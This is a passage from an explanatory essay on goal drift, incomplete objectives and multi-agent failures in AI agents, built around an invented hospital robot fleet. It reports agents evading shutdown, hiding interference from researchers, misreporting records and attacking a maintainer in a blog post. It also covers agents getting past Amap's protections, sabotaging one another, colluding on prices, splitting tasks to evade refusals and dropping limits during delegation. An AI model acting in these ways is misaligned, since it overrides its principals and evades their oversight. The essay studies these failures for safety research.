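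Training can strengthen or weaken this tendency. Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, gave the same 76 prompts to 16 successive versions of one small model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, to test for reasoning such as how to evade shutdown or hide unwanted behaviour. Such reasoning appeared in 25.0% of the earliest version's answers and in 38.2% after a round of preference training. The next stage was reinforcement learning that rewarded answers a program could check, as in mathematics and coding. The rate reached 46.1% after 200 steps of this stage but fell to 11.8% by the end. The 46.1% figure is uncertain because the two AI judges that scored the answers agreed on only 55% of them at that point. The test scored what the model wrote and gave it no opportunity to act.

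### Curiosity and other built-in motivations

An instrumental goal still needs some task to serve. Designers of open-ended learning robots remove the task altogether and let the robot explore, in the hope that it will pick up skills its users need later. Baldassarre, Duro and colleagues (2024), in *Purpose for Open-Ended Learning Robots*, describe three kinds of intrinsic motivation that can guide this exploration. Each produces a learning signal, and simple versions look like this:

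Novelty = the smallest value of ‖o − m‖ over all m in M

Surprise = ‖o′ − ô′‖²

Competence gain = C(g, now) − C(g, earlier)

Novelty is the distance between the current observation o and the most similar observation m in the robot's memory M. Surprise is the prediction error of the robot's world model, the gap between what the robot observes next, o′, and what the model predicted, ô′. Competence gain is the recent rise in C, the robot's success rate at a goal g. If a robot's success rate at calling a lift rises from 40% to 60%, its competence gain is 0.2. Competence gain drops to zero once the robot has mastered the goal and stays at zero if the robot never improves, so it steers the robot towards goals it is currently learning. Surprise, by contrast, never fades if a faulty lift door opens at random, because no model can predict when the door will open.

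Designers give a curious robot a signal that doesn't specify a goal, and the robot forms whatever goals its surroundings suggest. It can therefore form goals that nobody stored in advance, unlike the agents that Luck and colleagues describe, which retrieve their goals from a store.

Baldassarre and colleagues judge such a robot by what it can do afterwards. It first explores alone, and then users set it tasks. The ideal settings for its controller are

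θ* = arg max E( E R(g) )

where θ stands for the controller's settings, and R(g) is the total reward for performance on goal g. The inner average is over what happens when the robot pursues g using a policy π(a | s, g, θ), which selects an action a in state s. The outer average is over goals drawn from a distribution τ(g) of all the goals possible in that environment, which stands for everything a user might ask for.

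The objective gives no special weight to the goals that people care about. Suppose a ward offers 1,000 possible goals, all equally likely under τ, and its staff only ever ask for ten. If success counts as 1 and failure as 0, a robot that masters only those ten averages 0.01, while one that masters 500 of the others averages 0.5 and is useless to the staff. The robot can't calculate this average while it explores, so it follows the intrinsic signals instead. In a small laboratory, whatever it learns is likely to match a later request. But a real building offers practically unlimited things to learn, and Baldassarre and colleagues warn that the robot may explore a small part of them and be unable to do the tasks its users later set.

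Baldassarre and colleagues also warn that the robot might search a personal bag, break fragile objects or enter a forbidden room. The bag would trigger all three motivations, because its contents are new to the robot and hard to predict, and opening the clasp is a skill that improves with practice. None of the three formulas includes a term for who owns the bag. They propose to correct this by tying exploration to a stated human purpose.

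### Goals from other agents

A robot may also take its goal from another agent. Drawing on Cristiano Castelfranchi's idea of goal autonomy, Luck and colleagues hold that an autonomous agent decides whether to adopt another agent's goal, and adopts it to further its own ends. For example, a robot asked to hold a lift might agree because it expects the other robot to do the same for it later. Help can also go beyond the request. In the hyper-critical help that Castelfranchi and Falcone described, the helper takes up interests that the client never mentioned.

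Under this account, the agent checks that a goal serves its own ends, but nothing requires it to check that the goal also serves its designers. For example, two robots could trade favours that benefit them both but disadvantage every patient waiting for a lift.

An agent can imitate another agent's drift even when it recognises the right goal. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models in the same investment simulation. GPT-4o mini ran the fund for 30 steps and drifted from its goal of maximising profit. Other models then received its full record and took over for ten steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued to drift, although both had kept to the goal when they ran the fund from the start. The reasoning version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually recognised the right goal but struggled to act on it. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini recovered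 fully. When the record also contained a 32-step temporary goal, only GPT-5.1 recovered consistently.

The effect depends on the setting. In a second simulation, the agents sorted emergency patients, and only Qwen3-235B still showed notable drift after a similar handover. Their written goal was to put insured patients first, but they were under pressure to put the sickest first. The test would count drift toward treating the sickest first as a failure, although most hospitals would want it.

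### Drift under pressure and loss of rules

The agent's surroundings can also push it away from its goal. Arike and colleagues exposed their fund managers to 30 steps of emails and news articles that favoured the competing goal but never directly told the agent to switch. They ran each test with 20 random seeds. When the instructions simply stated the goal, drift scores for actions ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 for emissions. Adding that this was the agent's "one and only goal" reduced drift significantly in every model. Menon and colleagues later found almost no drift in newer models under similar pressure, though GPT-4o mini still drifted. They used an even stricter prompt, so their result should not be compared directly with the 0.93.

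*Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026) found that how well coding agents keep to a rule depends on which value the rule favours. Saebo and colleagues gave three models a series of 12 programming tasks, with a standing rule that favoured one value over another and code comments that argued against the rule. They ran each series ten times. When the rule put efficiency ahead of security, GPT-5 mini obeyed it at first but was breaking it in every run by the ninth task. When the rule put security first, there was little drift. GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 generally drifted towards security and privacy, while Grok Code Fast 1 drifted away from privacy. Saebo and colleagues infer that models hold some values more strongly than others, and that anyone able to edit the code could exploit this by inventing a security concern.

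An agent can also depart from its instructions because it loses track of one. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026) reports that over a long conversation, agents become less likely to obey prohibitions but continue to meet positive requirements. The proposed cause is that a prohibition near the start competes with all the later text for the model's attention. Another possible cause is that each time an agent meets a requirement, it leaves an example that it can copy later, whereas obeying a prohibition leaves no such example. In the invented hospital, an agent would then start breaking a rule against blocking lifts sooner than a rule to log every delivery.

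Agents on long tasks also summarise their own history to save space, and the summary may leave out a rule. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) measured the effect in seven models with nine rules, such as a ban on emailing people outside the company. No model broke a rule while it was in view, but after one round of summarising, the models broke it in 30% of runs, ranging from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5. Violations rose by 50 percentage points for company-specific rules and by 6 for general safety norms. In a separate test on GLM-5.1, a summary without the rule led to violations in 60% of runs, and restoring the rule brought this back to zero. Deleting a rule turns an explicit goal into one the agent has no record of, like free lifts in the invented hospital, but it does not give the agent a new goal.

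### Whether the word "goal" is literal

The robots that Baldassarre and colleagues propose carry internal representations of the states they are meant to reach, which an engineer could in principle inspect. Language models have no obvious equivalent, so Arike and colleagues adopt what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance. This means treating a complex system as a rational agent with goals whenever that gives useful predictions, without making claims about what happens inside it. Thorstad notes that many arguments for instrumental convergence rely on the stronger assumption that artificial agents really are well described as having goals and optimising for them.

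Some evidence supports a more literal reading of agents' "own goals". Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found that models took a permitted shortcut much less often once it was useless, as one would expect of an agent with an aim. When Arike and colleagues asked their agents at the end of a run which goal they were following, the answers closely matched the measured drift. Other results fit this reading badly. Drift seems to come partly from copying earlier behaviour, and some of Menon and colleagues' agents could identify the right goal but not pursue it. Alparslan and colleagues stress that a positive score on their test does not show that the model has a corresponding inner goal; showing that would require looking inside the model.

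For today's language-model agents, the cautious reading seems safer, but the source of the behaviour affects how to stop it. If the hypothetical robot stores the goal of holding a lift, the staff can find and delete that goal. If the robot is copying its own log, clearing the log may be enough. If the tendency comes from training, neither will work, and the robot will keep going back to the lift until someone retrains it.

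## Why unstated human aims are left out

If the invented robots' instructions had also mentioned patients, a robot would have had a reason not to hold a lift. The invented hospital's managers could add that aim, but they would also insist on clear fire doors, locked medicine cabinets and stocked supply rooms, and they would think of some of these requirements only after a robot had violated one.

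### Contracts with gaps

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares an agent's reward function, the rule that scores its actions, to a contract between an employer and a worker. Ideally, each would be what economists call a complete contingent contract, which fixes the reward for every action in every situation. In practice, people can rarely write one. Even 20 yes-or-no facts about a hospital ward, such as whether a stretcher is waiting or a fire drill is under way, combine into 1,048,576 situations. A single rule can cover many of them, but whoever writes it has to be sure it is right in all of them. A promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 looks complete, but neither side intends the buyer to pay for rotten peas.

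Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield match the reasons for gaps in contracts to reasons for gaps in rewards. Drafters don't think of everything, which is why the invented hospital left out the lifts. Thinking of more takes time and money, so at some point they stop. They may be able to name a condition but not enforce it, because no court could check it. The equivalent for a robot is a condition nobody knows how to teach it, such as whether the person at the lift is in distress. Drafters also leave some gaps deliberately, because they expect to know more later or trust a court to fill the gap sensibly. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that faulty rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

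People manage with incomplete contracts because law and custom in effect add unwritten terms. Suppose a contract pays a worker for each box she carries across a room, and one day a vase stands in her way. The contract never mentions vases, but she walks around it because she knows that if she broke it she might have to pay for it, lose her job or her good name, or feel ashamed. A robot whose reward counts only the boxes ignores the vase, since breaking it would not change the reward.

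Everyday requests rely on the same kind of unwritten term. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) gives the example of an instruction to buy someone new shoes. Any reasonable listener understands that the shoes must fit, stay within the buyer's budget and arrive in good time. An agent may take the instruction literally and pursue the shoes at the expense of everything else the buyer values.

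Designers can't solve this by writing all the customs into the robot, because customs depend on circumstances. If the boxes hold equipment that injured patients urgently need, nobody cares about the vase, unless it is sacred and the patients believe that breaking it will slow their recovery. The worker copes by predicting how people around her would judge an action and giving that judgement weight. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution will need agents that can do both, but they offer this as a research programme and do not test it.

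The comparison with employment is imperfect because an agent seems to have only the goal its designer gave it, while a worker has her own interests and needs a reason to serve her employer's. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield answer that once the written reward differs from what the designer wants, the agent can earn a high reward at the designer's expense. An agent that generates its own goals is even more like a worker, since some of its aims did not come from the designer.

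Economists also have reason to be wary of stronger rewards for the measurable part of a job. Bengt Holmstrom and Paul Milgrom argued in 1991 that a fixed salary may be better for teachers than pay tied to test scores, because score-based pay would lead teachers to neglect what is harder to measure, such as creative problem-solving. Similarly, a larger reward for fast delivery could make the invented fleet worse for patients.

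### What optimisation does to an omitted aim

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove when such an omission does harm. In their model, the state of the world s is a list of L attributes that a person values, each with a minimum value. The true value U(s) rises with every attribute. The constraint C(s) ≤ 0 represents limited resources. C also rises with every attribute, so once the limit is reached, raising one attribute means lowering another. The robot maximises a different function that depends on only J of the attributes (J < L).

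Suppose the lift in the invented hospital is available for 60 minutes per hour. Let r be the minutes used by robots and p the minutes used by patients, with r + p ≤ 60 and r, p ≥ 0. Let the true value be √r + √p, so each group's first few minutes add the most value. The written objective rewards deliveries, which increase with r, but leaves out p.

| Robots' minutes (r) | Patients' minutes (p) | Delivery score (√r) | True value (√r + √p) |
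|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 0 | 7.75 |
| 15 | 45 | 3.87 | 10.58 |
| 30 | 30 | 5.48 | 10.95 |
| 45 | 15 | 6.71 | 10.58 |
| 59 | 1 | 7.68 | 8.68 |
| 60 | 0 | 7.75 | 7.75 |

As the robots get more lift time, the delivery score and the true value rise together until the split is even, so a manager who watched only deliveries would correctly conclude that things were improving. After that, deliveries keep improving while the true value falls. The last minute given to the robots adds 0.06 to the delivery score and takes 1 from the patients' side, which returns the true value to 7.75, where it was before the robots had any lift time.

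By Theorem 1, if the optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its floor in that state. If patients still had one minute, the robots could take it and raise their score, so the state would not be final. The same result holds for any objective that rises with r and ignores p, with or without square roots.

This depends on competition for the same resource. If the robots in the example had their own service lift, they would gain nothing by taking minutes from patients. It also depends on the robots pushing their objective as far as they can, which a robot that stops after delivering its box does not do. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add that the final state need not be bad. If patients hardly ever used the lift, giving all 60 minutes to the robots might be close to ideal.

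In the lift example the true value can't drop below 7.75, because patients can't have fewer than zero minutes. Theorem 2 gives the conditions for losses without limit. For every level of value u, the set of states that are both possible and worth at least u must be compact, meaning closed and bounded. Roughly, changing the world too far in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable. This holds, for example, when values and costs add up separately across attributes, each further unit costs at least some fixed minimum, and its value relative to its cost falls towards zero. If the sets are compact and an omitted attribute has a low enough floor, pursuing any incomplete objective to its limit will push the true value below u, however low u is. Unlike lift time, the health of a patient waiting for surgery can fall well past the point where extra deliveries could make up for it.

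Choosing more carefully which aims to include doesn't avoid the problem. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell model a recommendation system whose designers value advertising revenue, engagement quality, variety and community well-being. The researchers tried every pair of these aims as the written objective, and each time the total value eventually fell below its starting point.

Two changes to the model help. The first is to have the robots hold every omitted attribute constant, so that any gain on the written objective is a real gain. But somebody has to tell the robots what to hold constant, and that list is long and largely unknown, which was the original difficulty. The second is to let people revise the objective as they go, so that it always contains whatever they care about most at that moment. In the lift example, one more minute is worth about 1/(2√r) if used for deliveries and 1/(2√p) if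 used for patients. The minute is worth more for deliveries until r reaches 30, so the staff can safely tell the robots to maximise deliveries up to that point and then stop them. Revising the objective works only if the robots waste nothing and change the world slowly compared with the time people take to react.

Suppose that each day the invented robots take one more minute of every hour of lift time. Staff who review the fleet weekly catch them on day 35, when the true value is 10.92 and almost nothing has been lost. Staff who wait until day 60 find that patients have no lift time left. The model also assumes that people can see the whole state, but nobody in the invented hospital has been measuring patients' minutes.

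### Two cases from 2026

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a Python charting library. The project accepts new code only if a human who understands the changes is involved, he explains in a post quoted in Daring Fireball's *An OpenClaw AI Agent Wrote and Published a Hit Piece* (2026). In February 2026, an agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a small performance improvement, and Shambaugh rejected it. The agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written that accused him of prejudice (Willison, 2026).

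The agent ran on OpenClaw, software that gives agents broad permissions and tools for personal use. Shambaugh later published a statement from the agent's anonymous operator in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* on The Shamblog. The operator had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software and to blog about its work. When the agent reported comments on its code, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before the agent published it.

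No one seems to have told the agent that maintainers are entitled to refuse code, which a human contributor would take for granted. A human would usually also have a reputation to protect, and Anthropic points out that agents have none to lose. But omission doesn't fully explain the case, because the agent's instruction file told it "Don't stand down" and to push back when necessary. The same file also told it not to be an asshole, a vague rule against the attack that the agent either failed to apply or gave less weight than the combative lines.

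It is also uncertain how much the agent did by itself. Shambaugh puts the odds at 75% that it acted without direction, 20% that the operator directed or approved the attack, and 5% that there was no agent and a human wrote the post. Even if the agent acted alone, either it or the operator may have written the combative lines in its instruction file, which invited the agent to rewrite it. If the agent wrote them, its refusal to back down was partly a goal it had set itself. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) treats the incident as a real-world warning sign. That seems fair, though one case with an unverified operator can't show how common such behaviour is.

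The agents in the other case had a more trivial task, which was to find facts such as which entrance to Chengdu Zoo most people use. They tried to get these from Amap, a map service owned by the Chinese company Alibaba. When Amap blocked their routine requests, the agents looked for ways around its protections. The activity ran from 28 September to 8 October 2026, according to a Reuters report in The Indian Express, *China’s Tencent says AI agents showed unintended browsing behaviour*. Swarmchasers, a group of independent researchers, recorded 2,818 attempts, most of which failed, and linked the agents to Tencent's cloud service. Tencent said it had been using the agents to evaluate other companies' models. In a statement quoted in TechRadar's *'Some agents exhibited unintended web-browsing behavior'* (2026), it acknowledged "unintended web-browsing behavior" but said it had found no sign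 of deliberate targeting or coordination.

A Bloomberg Opinion column in Mint also reports that the agents probed protected systems, though the researchers found no evidence that they got into private ones. When questioned by a reporter, the agents said they were trying to give users the most accurate answer possible. An agent's account of its own reasons is weak evidence, but this one is consistent with the task. Rowan Howard-Jones, one of the researchers, compares the situation to asking an agent for her bank balance and forgetting to give it her login details. She would expect the agent to come back without an answer, not break into the bank.

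The person who asks about a zoo entrance wants an answer only if the agent can get it by acceptable means, but would not think to say so. If Tencent's staff did write down such a limit, the agents broke an explicit rule, and the case is not an example of an unstated aim. Either way, the case fits Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues' finding that agents take shortcuts far more often when the approved procedure is blocked.

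In September 2026 the research organisation Transluce described similar behaviour in agents that tried to exploit weaknesses at three public data providers while doing ordinary data-gathering tasks. Transluce saw none of these attempts succeed, but the public records were incomplete, according to Exame's *Agentes de IA tentam driblar proteções do 'Google Maps' chinês* (2026).

### Whether newer models fill the gaps

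One might reply that this applies only to machines that know nothing beyond their reward. Language models have learned from an enormous amount of human writing, so one told to buy shoes presumably knows that shoes come in sizes. In terms of the vase example, machines have become much better since 2018 at predicting what people would object to.

But the worker with the boxes also cared what people would think, and knowledge alone does not make an agent care. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorems do not assume that the robot is ignorant. A hypothetical robot could know exactly how long each patient had been waiting and still take the last minute of lift time, if what it was maximising did not include patients' time. So the reply needs evidence about what newer models do, as well as what they know. The 2026 measurements below were designed for other purposes and bear on it only indirectly.

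Some of the evidence supports the reply. In Menon and colleagues' simulation with emergency patients, an agent that drifted towards treating the sickest first would have been closer to an unstated human aim than its instructions were. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 took no shortcuts in Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues' tests, which also supports the reply, but both models had been given rules, and vaguer rules led to more shortcuts across the ten models.

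Anthropic found a large difference in how its models handle conflict with other agents. It told three copies of a model to convert the same program into three different languages, without telling any of them about the others. None had instructions on how to treat another agent that got in the way. Across 120 runs per model, 98% of those with the recent Mythos 5 ended in a truce, while most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Yet Mythos-class models often locked the other agents out before agreeing to a truce, which might not be good enough for someone whose work depended on the shared program.

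Lynch and colleagues provide opposing evidence. In one of their simulations, a research team scheduled an experiment over an agent's objections. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered without permission in 19 of 20 runs, and in 11 of them it hid what it had done. Claude Opus 4.6 intervened openly in 13 runs, Opus 4.7 in 2 and Opus 4.8 in 5. The team's wishes were plain in this scenario, so a better guess at unstated intentions would not have helped.

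In another simulation, GPT-5.5 worked for a fictional founder who was closing his company and had paid himself $35,000. In one run, it drafted a reply to an investor that left out the payment, and at the founder's request it removed the payment from the company's records. In another run, it recognised that the figure intended for investors was misleading and refused to send it. The model could evidently see what an honest assistant should do, but it did not reliably do it. Lynch and colleagues searched for failures and tailored their scenarios to some of the models, so their counts show that these failures recur but can't be used to rank the models or predict how often the failures happen in ordinary use.

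The reply seems right about what newer models know and partly right about how they behave. How much that helps depends on the number of agents and how often each one has to judge correctly. If each of the 100 robots in the invented fleet respected the unwritten rule about lifts 99% of the time, and their mistakes were independent, there would still be a 63% chance at any given moment that at least one was breaking it.

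## Why well-behaved agents can form a badly behaved group

Robots could fill a hospital's lifts even if each one used them very little. Suppose the hospital has one lift, and each of the 100 robots in the invented fleet holds it for only 36 seconds an hour. No patient would mind a wait that short, and an inspector who followed any one robot all day would find nothing wrong with it. Together, however, the robots occupy the lift for 3,600 seconds, which is the whole hour.

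A property composes if a group has it whenever every member has it. Lightness doesn't compose, because a fleet of light robots can still be too heavy for the floor. According to *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026), a review for the Cooperative AI Foundation, many safety properties don't compose either. A group can have dangerous capabilities that none of its members has, and it can lack corrigibility even if every member is corrigible.

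Researchers who want an AI system to be safe usually try to align it, which means getting it to act on the values and preferences of the person or organisation it works for. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, argue that this is not enough once agents interact, because capable, aligned agents with very similar objectives can still produce disastrous results together. They sort the failures by what the agents want:

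| Failure | The agents' goals | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Miscoordination | The same | The agents choose actions that don't fit together |
| Conflict | Different, but not completely opposed | They end up with a result that could be better for one of them at no cost to the rest |
| Collusion | Competing | They cooperate where people wanted them to compete |

The overfull lift is a conflict of this kind if each robot cares only about its own deliveries. Language models have done badly at such problems. Hammond and colleagues describe a set of tests from 2024 in which 15 models had to share a fishing lake, a pasture or a limit on pollution. Even the most advanced kept the resource from collapsing only 54% of the time.

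A stronger claim is that a group can have a goal that none of its members has. A single termite has no plan for a mound, but an observer can predict much of what a colony does by supposing that it wants to build one. Hammond and colleagues imagine moderation bots on a social network, each told only to raise engagement or filter out unpopular content, that together shift users' political views. They call the topic speculative, and knew of no case among language-model agents when they wrote. Anderson thinks recent incidents have borne out several of their warnings, and his main example is a 2026 cybersecurity test in which OpenAI's agents jointly attacked another company, Hugging Face. But he thinks the agents that joined in had probably been looking for ways to cheat already, so the incident is poor evidence that harmless agents can form a harmful group.

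Much simpler causes are better documented. People may give agents instructions that can't all be followed, copies of one model may all make the same choice, and agents may fail to pass on a limit when they hand work to one another.

### Instructions that cannot all be met

In the Anthropic experiment with three copies of one model, each instruction was reasonable on its own. One copy had to convert a program into Go, another had to convert the same program into Rust, and the third had to convert it into TypeScript. Each copy worked on its own virtual machine, but the program ran on a fourth machine that all three could change. Each model was tested in 120 four-hour runs.

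Agents on every model soon decided that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and began to sabotage one another. They cut off one another's access, shut down one another's programs and disguised their own. Anthropic counted a run as ending by force if one agent locked the others out, by passivity if all but one gave up, and by truce if all three agreed to a settlement.

Of the Mythos 5 runs, 98% ended in a truce, so at most 2% ended through force or passivity. The older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 did much worse, though Anthropic doesn't give an exact breakdown for them in its text. Hyrax, a software vendor that wrote about the experiment, says 61% of Sonnet 4.6 runs and 60% of Opus 4.6 runs ended by force. Most runs with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models were settled within two hours, while dozens with the two older models were still unresolved when time ran out.

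In many of the truces, the agents removed their sabotage, left written apologies and asked a human to step in. That seems the right outcome, since only a person could say which language the program should be in. But in several runs with Mythos 5, the agents settled the matter themselves with a contest over whose version performed best. The Rust agent looked for tests that would seem neutral to the others but still favour Rust. The losers accepted the result and dropped the task their users had given them. The contest was peaceful but bad for goal integrity, because two users lost what they had asked for under a rule no user had approved.

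Agents that sabotage one another are arguably not well behaved, but these would have looked well behaved in a test with one agent and one language, which is how developers test most models. The instructions alone did not determine the outcome, since every model faced the same contradiction and the newest one nearly always found a way out of it.

Agents can also get in one another's way when they share a goal. Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on American driving rules, which have drivers pull right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian conventions, which have them pull left. Together the two failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without the special training. Each specialised model would have acted correctly among drivers trained on the same rules. In the invented hospital, robots from two suppliers could likewise block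 a stretcher while both tried to get out of its way.

### Copies that make the same choice

Ten copies of one model with the same instructions may all do a job the same way, where ten people would usually find several ways to do it. When Anthropic started 30 agents at the same moment and asked them to build a game together, 18 of them each created a separate branch of the code and named it "mvp-game-loop". In a fiction workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs gave their first story the same title.

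A clash of names is easy to fix, but the same habit did more damage when Anthropic asked agents to manage jobs on a system with limited capacity. The agents had no way to coordinate, so they set up programs that asked for a place up to 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs, about one for every 20,500 requests. Asking often is a sensible tactic for a single agent, but it becomes ruinous when every agent does it.

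The same error rate can also do more harm when agents are similar. If each of the 100 invented robots breaks the unwritten rule about lifts 1% of the time, on average one robot is breaking it at any moment. If the robots err independently, the chance that ten or more are breaking it at once is below one in ten million. If they are such close copies that they all err together, none of them breaks it 99% of the time, and all 100 are in the way the other 1%. The average is still one robot, but a hospital can't work around 100 badly placed robots the way it can work around one.

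#### The pricing game

Anthropic put three to eight agents in a market where each could buy goods at a wholesale price of 10 and had to maximise its own profit. In this standard game, known as Bertrand competition, customers buy from the cheapest seller. If the game lasts one round, each seller has a reason to undercut the rest until the price falls almost to cost, but Anthropic's agents played many rounds. Given a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately, and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. Without a direct channel, they still matched one another's prices to the penny by reading the public listings.

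An invented example shows why keeping prices high can be profitable. Four sellers each have a unit cost of 10 and charge 12. They split 100 customers equally, so each earns 25 × 2 = 50 per round. A seller that cuts its price to 11.99 gets all 100 customers and earns 199 that round, but suppose the others then cut their prices too and nobody earns anything afterwards. If a seller values each round at δ times the one before, where δ is below 1, keeping the price at 12 is worth 50/(1 − δ) in total. This is more than 199 when δ is above about 0.75, so a patient seller told to maximise its profit has a good reason not to compete.

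The agents followed their instructions and left customers worse off. Anthropic links the result to agents behaving alike, which is plausible, but the calculation doesn't require the sellers to be copies of one another. Training also matters. Anderson reports that Claude models formed illegal cartels in a simulated business competition after Anthropic trained them on business tasks and on resisting hostile agents. The behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left that training out for Opus 4.8.

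Hammond and colleagues recommend using a variety of models to reduce correlated errors. This may be hard to achieve, because leading models are so expensive to train that a few of them are likely to power most agents. Anderson wants at least the monitoring systems to run on different models from the agents they monitor, ideally from different families. Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to vary more than those in its experiments, because they will have different histories and won't all be Claude. But variety can also cause collisions. Agents with different training may not all pick the same lift, as copies do, but they may step aside in different directions, as the two drivers showed.

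### Limits lost in delegation

When agents divide up a job, they pass on instructions along with the work. Suppose a planning agent in the invented hospital understands the unwritten rule that patients come first at the lifts. It divides the day's deliveries among floor agents, which divide them among ward agents, and so on down to the robots. Suppose, for illustration, that each handover passes on this rule with probability 0.98, independently of the others. The chance that n handovers all pass it on is then 0.98ⁿ.

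| Number of handovers | Chance that all of them keep the limit |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 |
| 5 | 0.90 |
| 20 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 0.13 |

A robot at the end of five handovers still has the limit nine times out of ten. But if 20 robots each get their instructions through a separate chain of five, there are 100 handovers, and the chance that every robot has the limit is only 0.13.

The assumption of independence is doubtful. If the agents are copies of one model, whatever makes one drop the limit will probably make the others drop it too. At the extreme, they all keep it or all drop it, and the limit survives all 100 handovers with probability 0.98. Some limits are also easier to drop than others. Suppose half are so obvious that no agent drops them, and each handover independently keeps each of the others with probability 0.96. The average for a single handover is still 0.98, but a limit chosen at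 random survives 100 handovers with probability (1 + 0.96¹⁰⁰)/2, or about 0.51.

Both changes raise the probability of a clean result above 0.13. They also concentrate the losses, either on days when every robot lacks the limit or on the same few less obvious limits every time. Real chains could differ from the model in other ways. An agent near the end might think of the patients without being told and restore the limit, or its brief might be too short to give it a reason to think of them.

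Hammond and colleagues measured a loss of this general kind. They took 100 news articles and had GPT-4 write ten factual questions about each. GPT-3.5 then rewrote every article repeatedly in different styles, such as for teenagers or with jokes, and answered the questions from the latest version. The share of correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite, so each rewrite kept roughly 94% of what was left. That is worse than the 0.98 in the table, but GPT-3.5 is an old model, and asking it to rewrite an article for teenagers is likely to make it leave things out. A limit that someone had marked as important would probably survive more rewrites.

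Dividing up a task can also hide its purpose, because an agent that sees only one piece has little chance of recognising what it is part of. People have exploited this. Anderson describes a hacking group that had Claude break an espionage campaign into harmless-looking pieces and pass them to other copies of Claude, which carried them out. In a 2024 study that Hammond and colleagues summarise, researchers paired a capable model that refused harmful requests with a weaker one that was less likely to refuse. Either model alone succeeded less than 3% of the time when asked for software with security holes, while the pair succeeded 43% of the time.

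### One agent compared with an organisation

A more direct test is to give the same job to one agent and to a group of agents built on the same model. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) did this with 12 tasks. In ten, a simulated consultancy advised a client on a business problem modelled on a case in which US federal agencies had punished a company. In the other two, a software team built a system to recommend news articles or to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents in each group had different roles but shared a goal, and in the main comparison nobody told them to ignore ethics.

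Each result received a business score and an ethics score. AI judges scored the consultancy's proposals, and the ethics score measured how well a proposal fitted the published principles on which Anthropic trains Claude. The software's ethics score was based on the number of false articles it recommended or sepsis cases it missed.

With Claude Opus 4.1, the organisations did better on business and worse on ethics than a single agent. In one consultancy task, a bank wanted to earn more from customers who kept extending their loans and paying late fees, many of them poor or from minorities. In the examples Shen and colleagues print, the single agent refused to help target these people and proposed fairer loans, scoring 2 out of 7 on business and 7 on ethics. The organisation proposed seeking out customers in low-income areas, and scored 5.5 and 2.5. Some of its agents had raised ethical concerns,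 but the only result in the final proposal was a plan to document the bank's defence against regulators.

Refusals explain part of the gap, since a refusal gets a perfect ethics score and single agents refused more often. On a scale of 1 to 7, single agents scored 2.92 points higher than organisations on ethics, and 2.27 points higher when Shen and colleagues removed the refusals. They also had people rate 74 proposals without being told which came from organisations. On a scale of 0 to 1, these raters gave organisations an average of 0.38 and single agents 0.72. The AI judges had given 0.42 and 0.85, so the gap seems to be real but somewhat smaller than in their scores.

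The transcripts suggest that the problem comes from delegation. Agents with a broad role raised concerns about the consultancy's plans, while those assigned only a web search or a financial projection did not. Agents tended not to follow limits that nobody had written into their subtasks. Single agents building the news system usually added fixed safeguards against false stories, but teams almost never did.

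The other agents did not reliably correct bad behaviour. When consultants objected, their colleagues ignored their emails and then stopped writing to them. In one software run, an agent devised a strategy that maximised misinformation and asked a second agent to approve it. The second agent had written a more balanced method itself, but it approved the request without mentioning the difference. Reviewers often just ran the existing tests. Changing the organisation's structure made little difference across 90 versions of the consultancy, each with between 3 and 16 agents.

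These results don't show how much of the gap comes from lost limits. The organisations were also better at their assigned goal, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorems imply that pursuing an incomplete objective more strongly will harm whatever it omits, even if only one agent is pursuing it. Agents may also break a limit that is written down. The brief for the news task demanded 5 million views and less than 5% misinformation, which could not both be achieved. In one example, even a single agent that had built in a penalty for misinformation ended up with 20% misinformation.

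A newer model changed the picture considerably. The table shows how far organisations fell behind single agents on ethics, on a scale of 0 to 1:

| Setting | Gap with Opus 4.1 | Gap with Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 0.483 | 0.045 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.154 | 0.007 |
| News recommendation | 0.142 | 0.142 |

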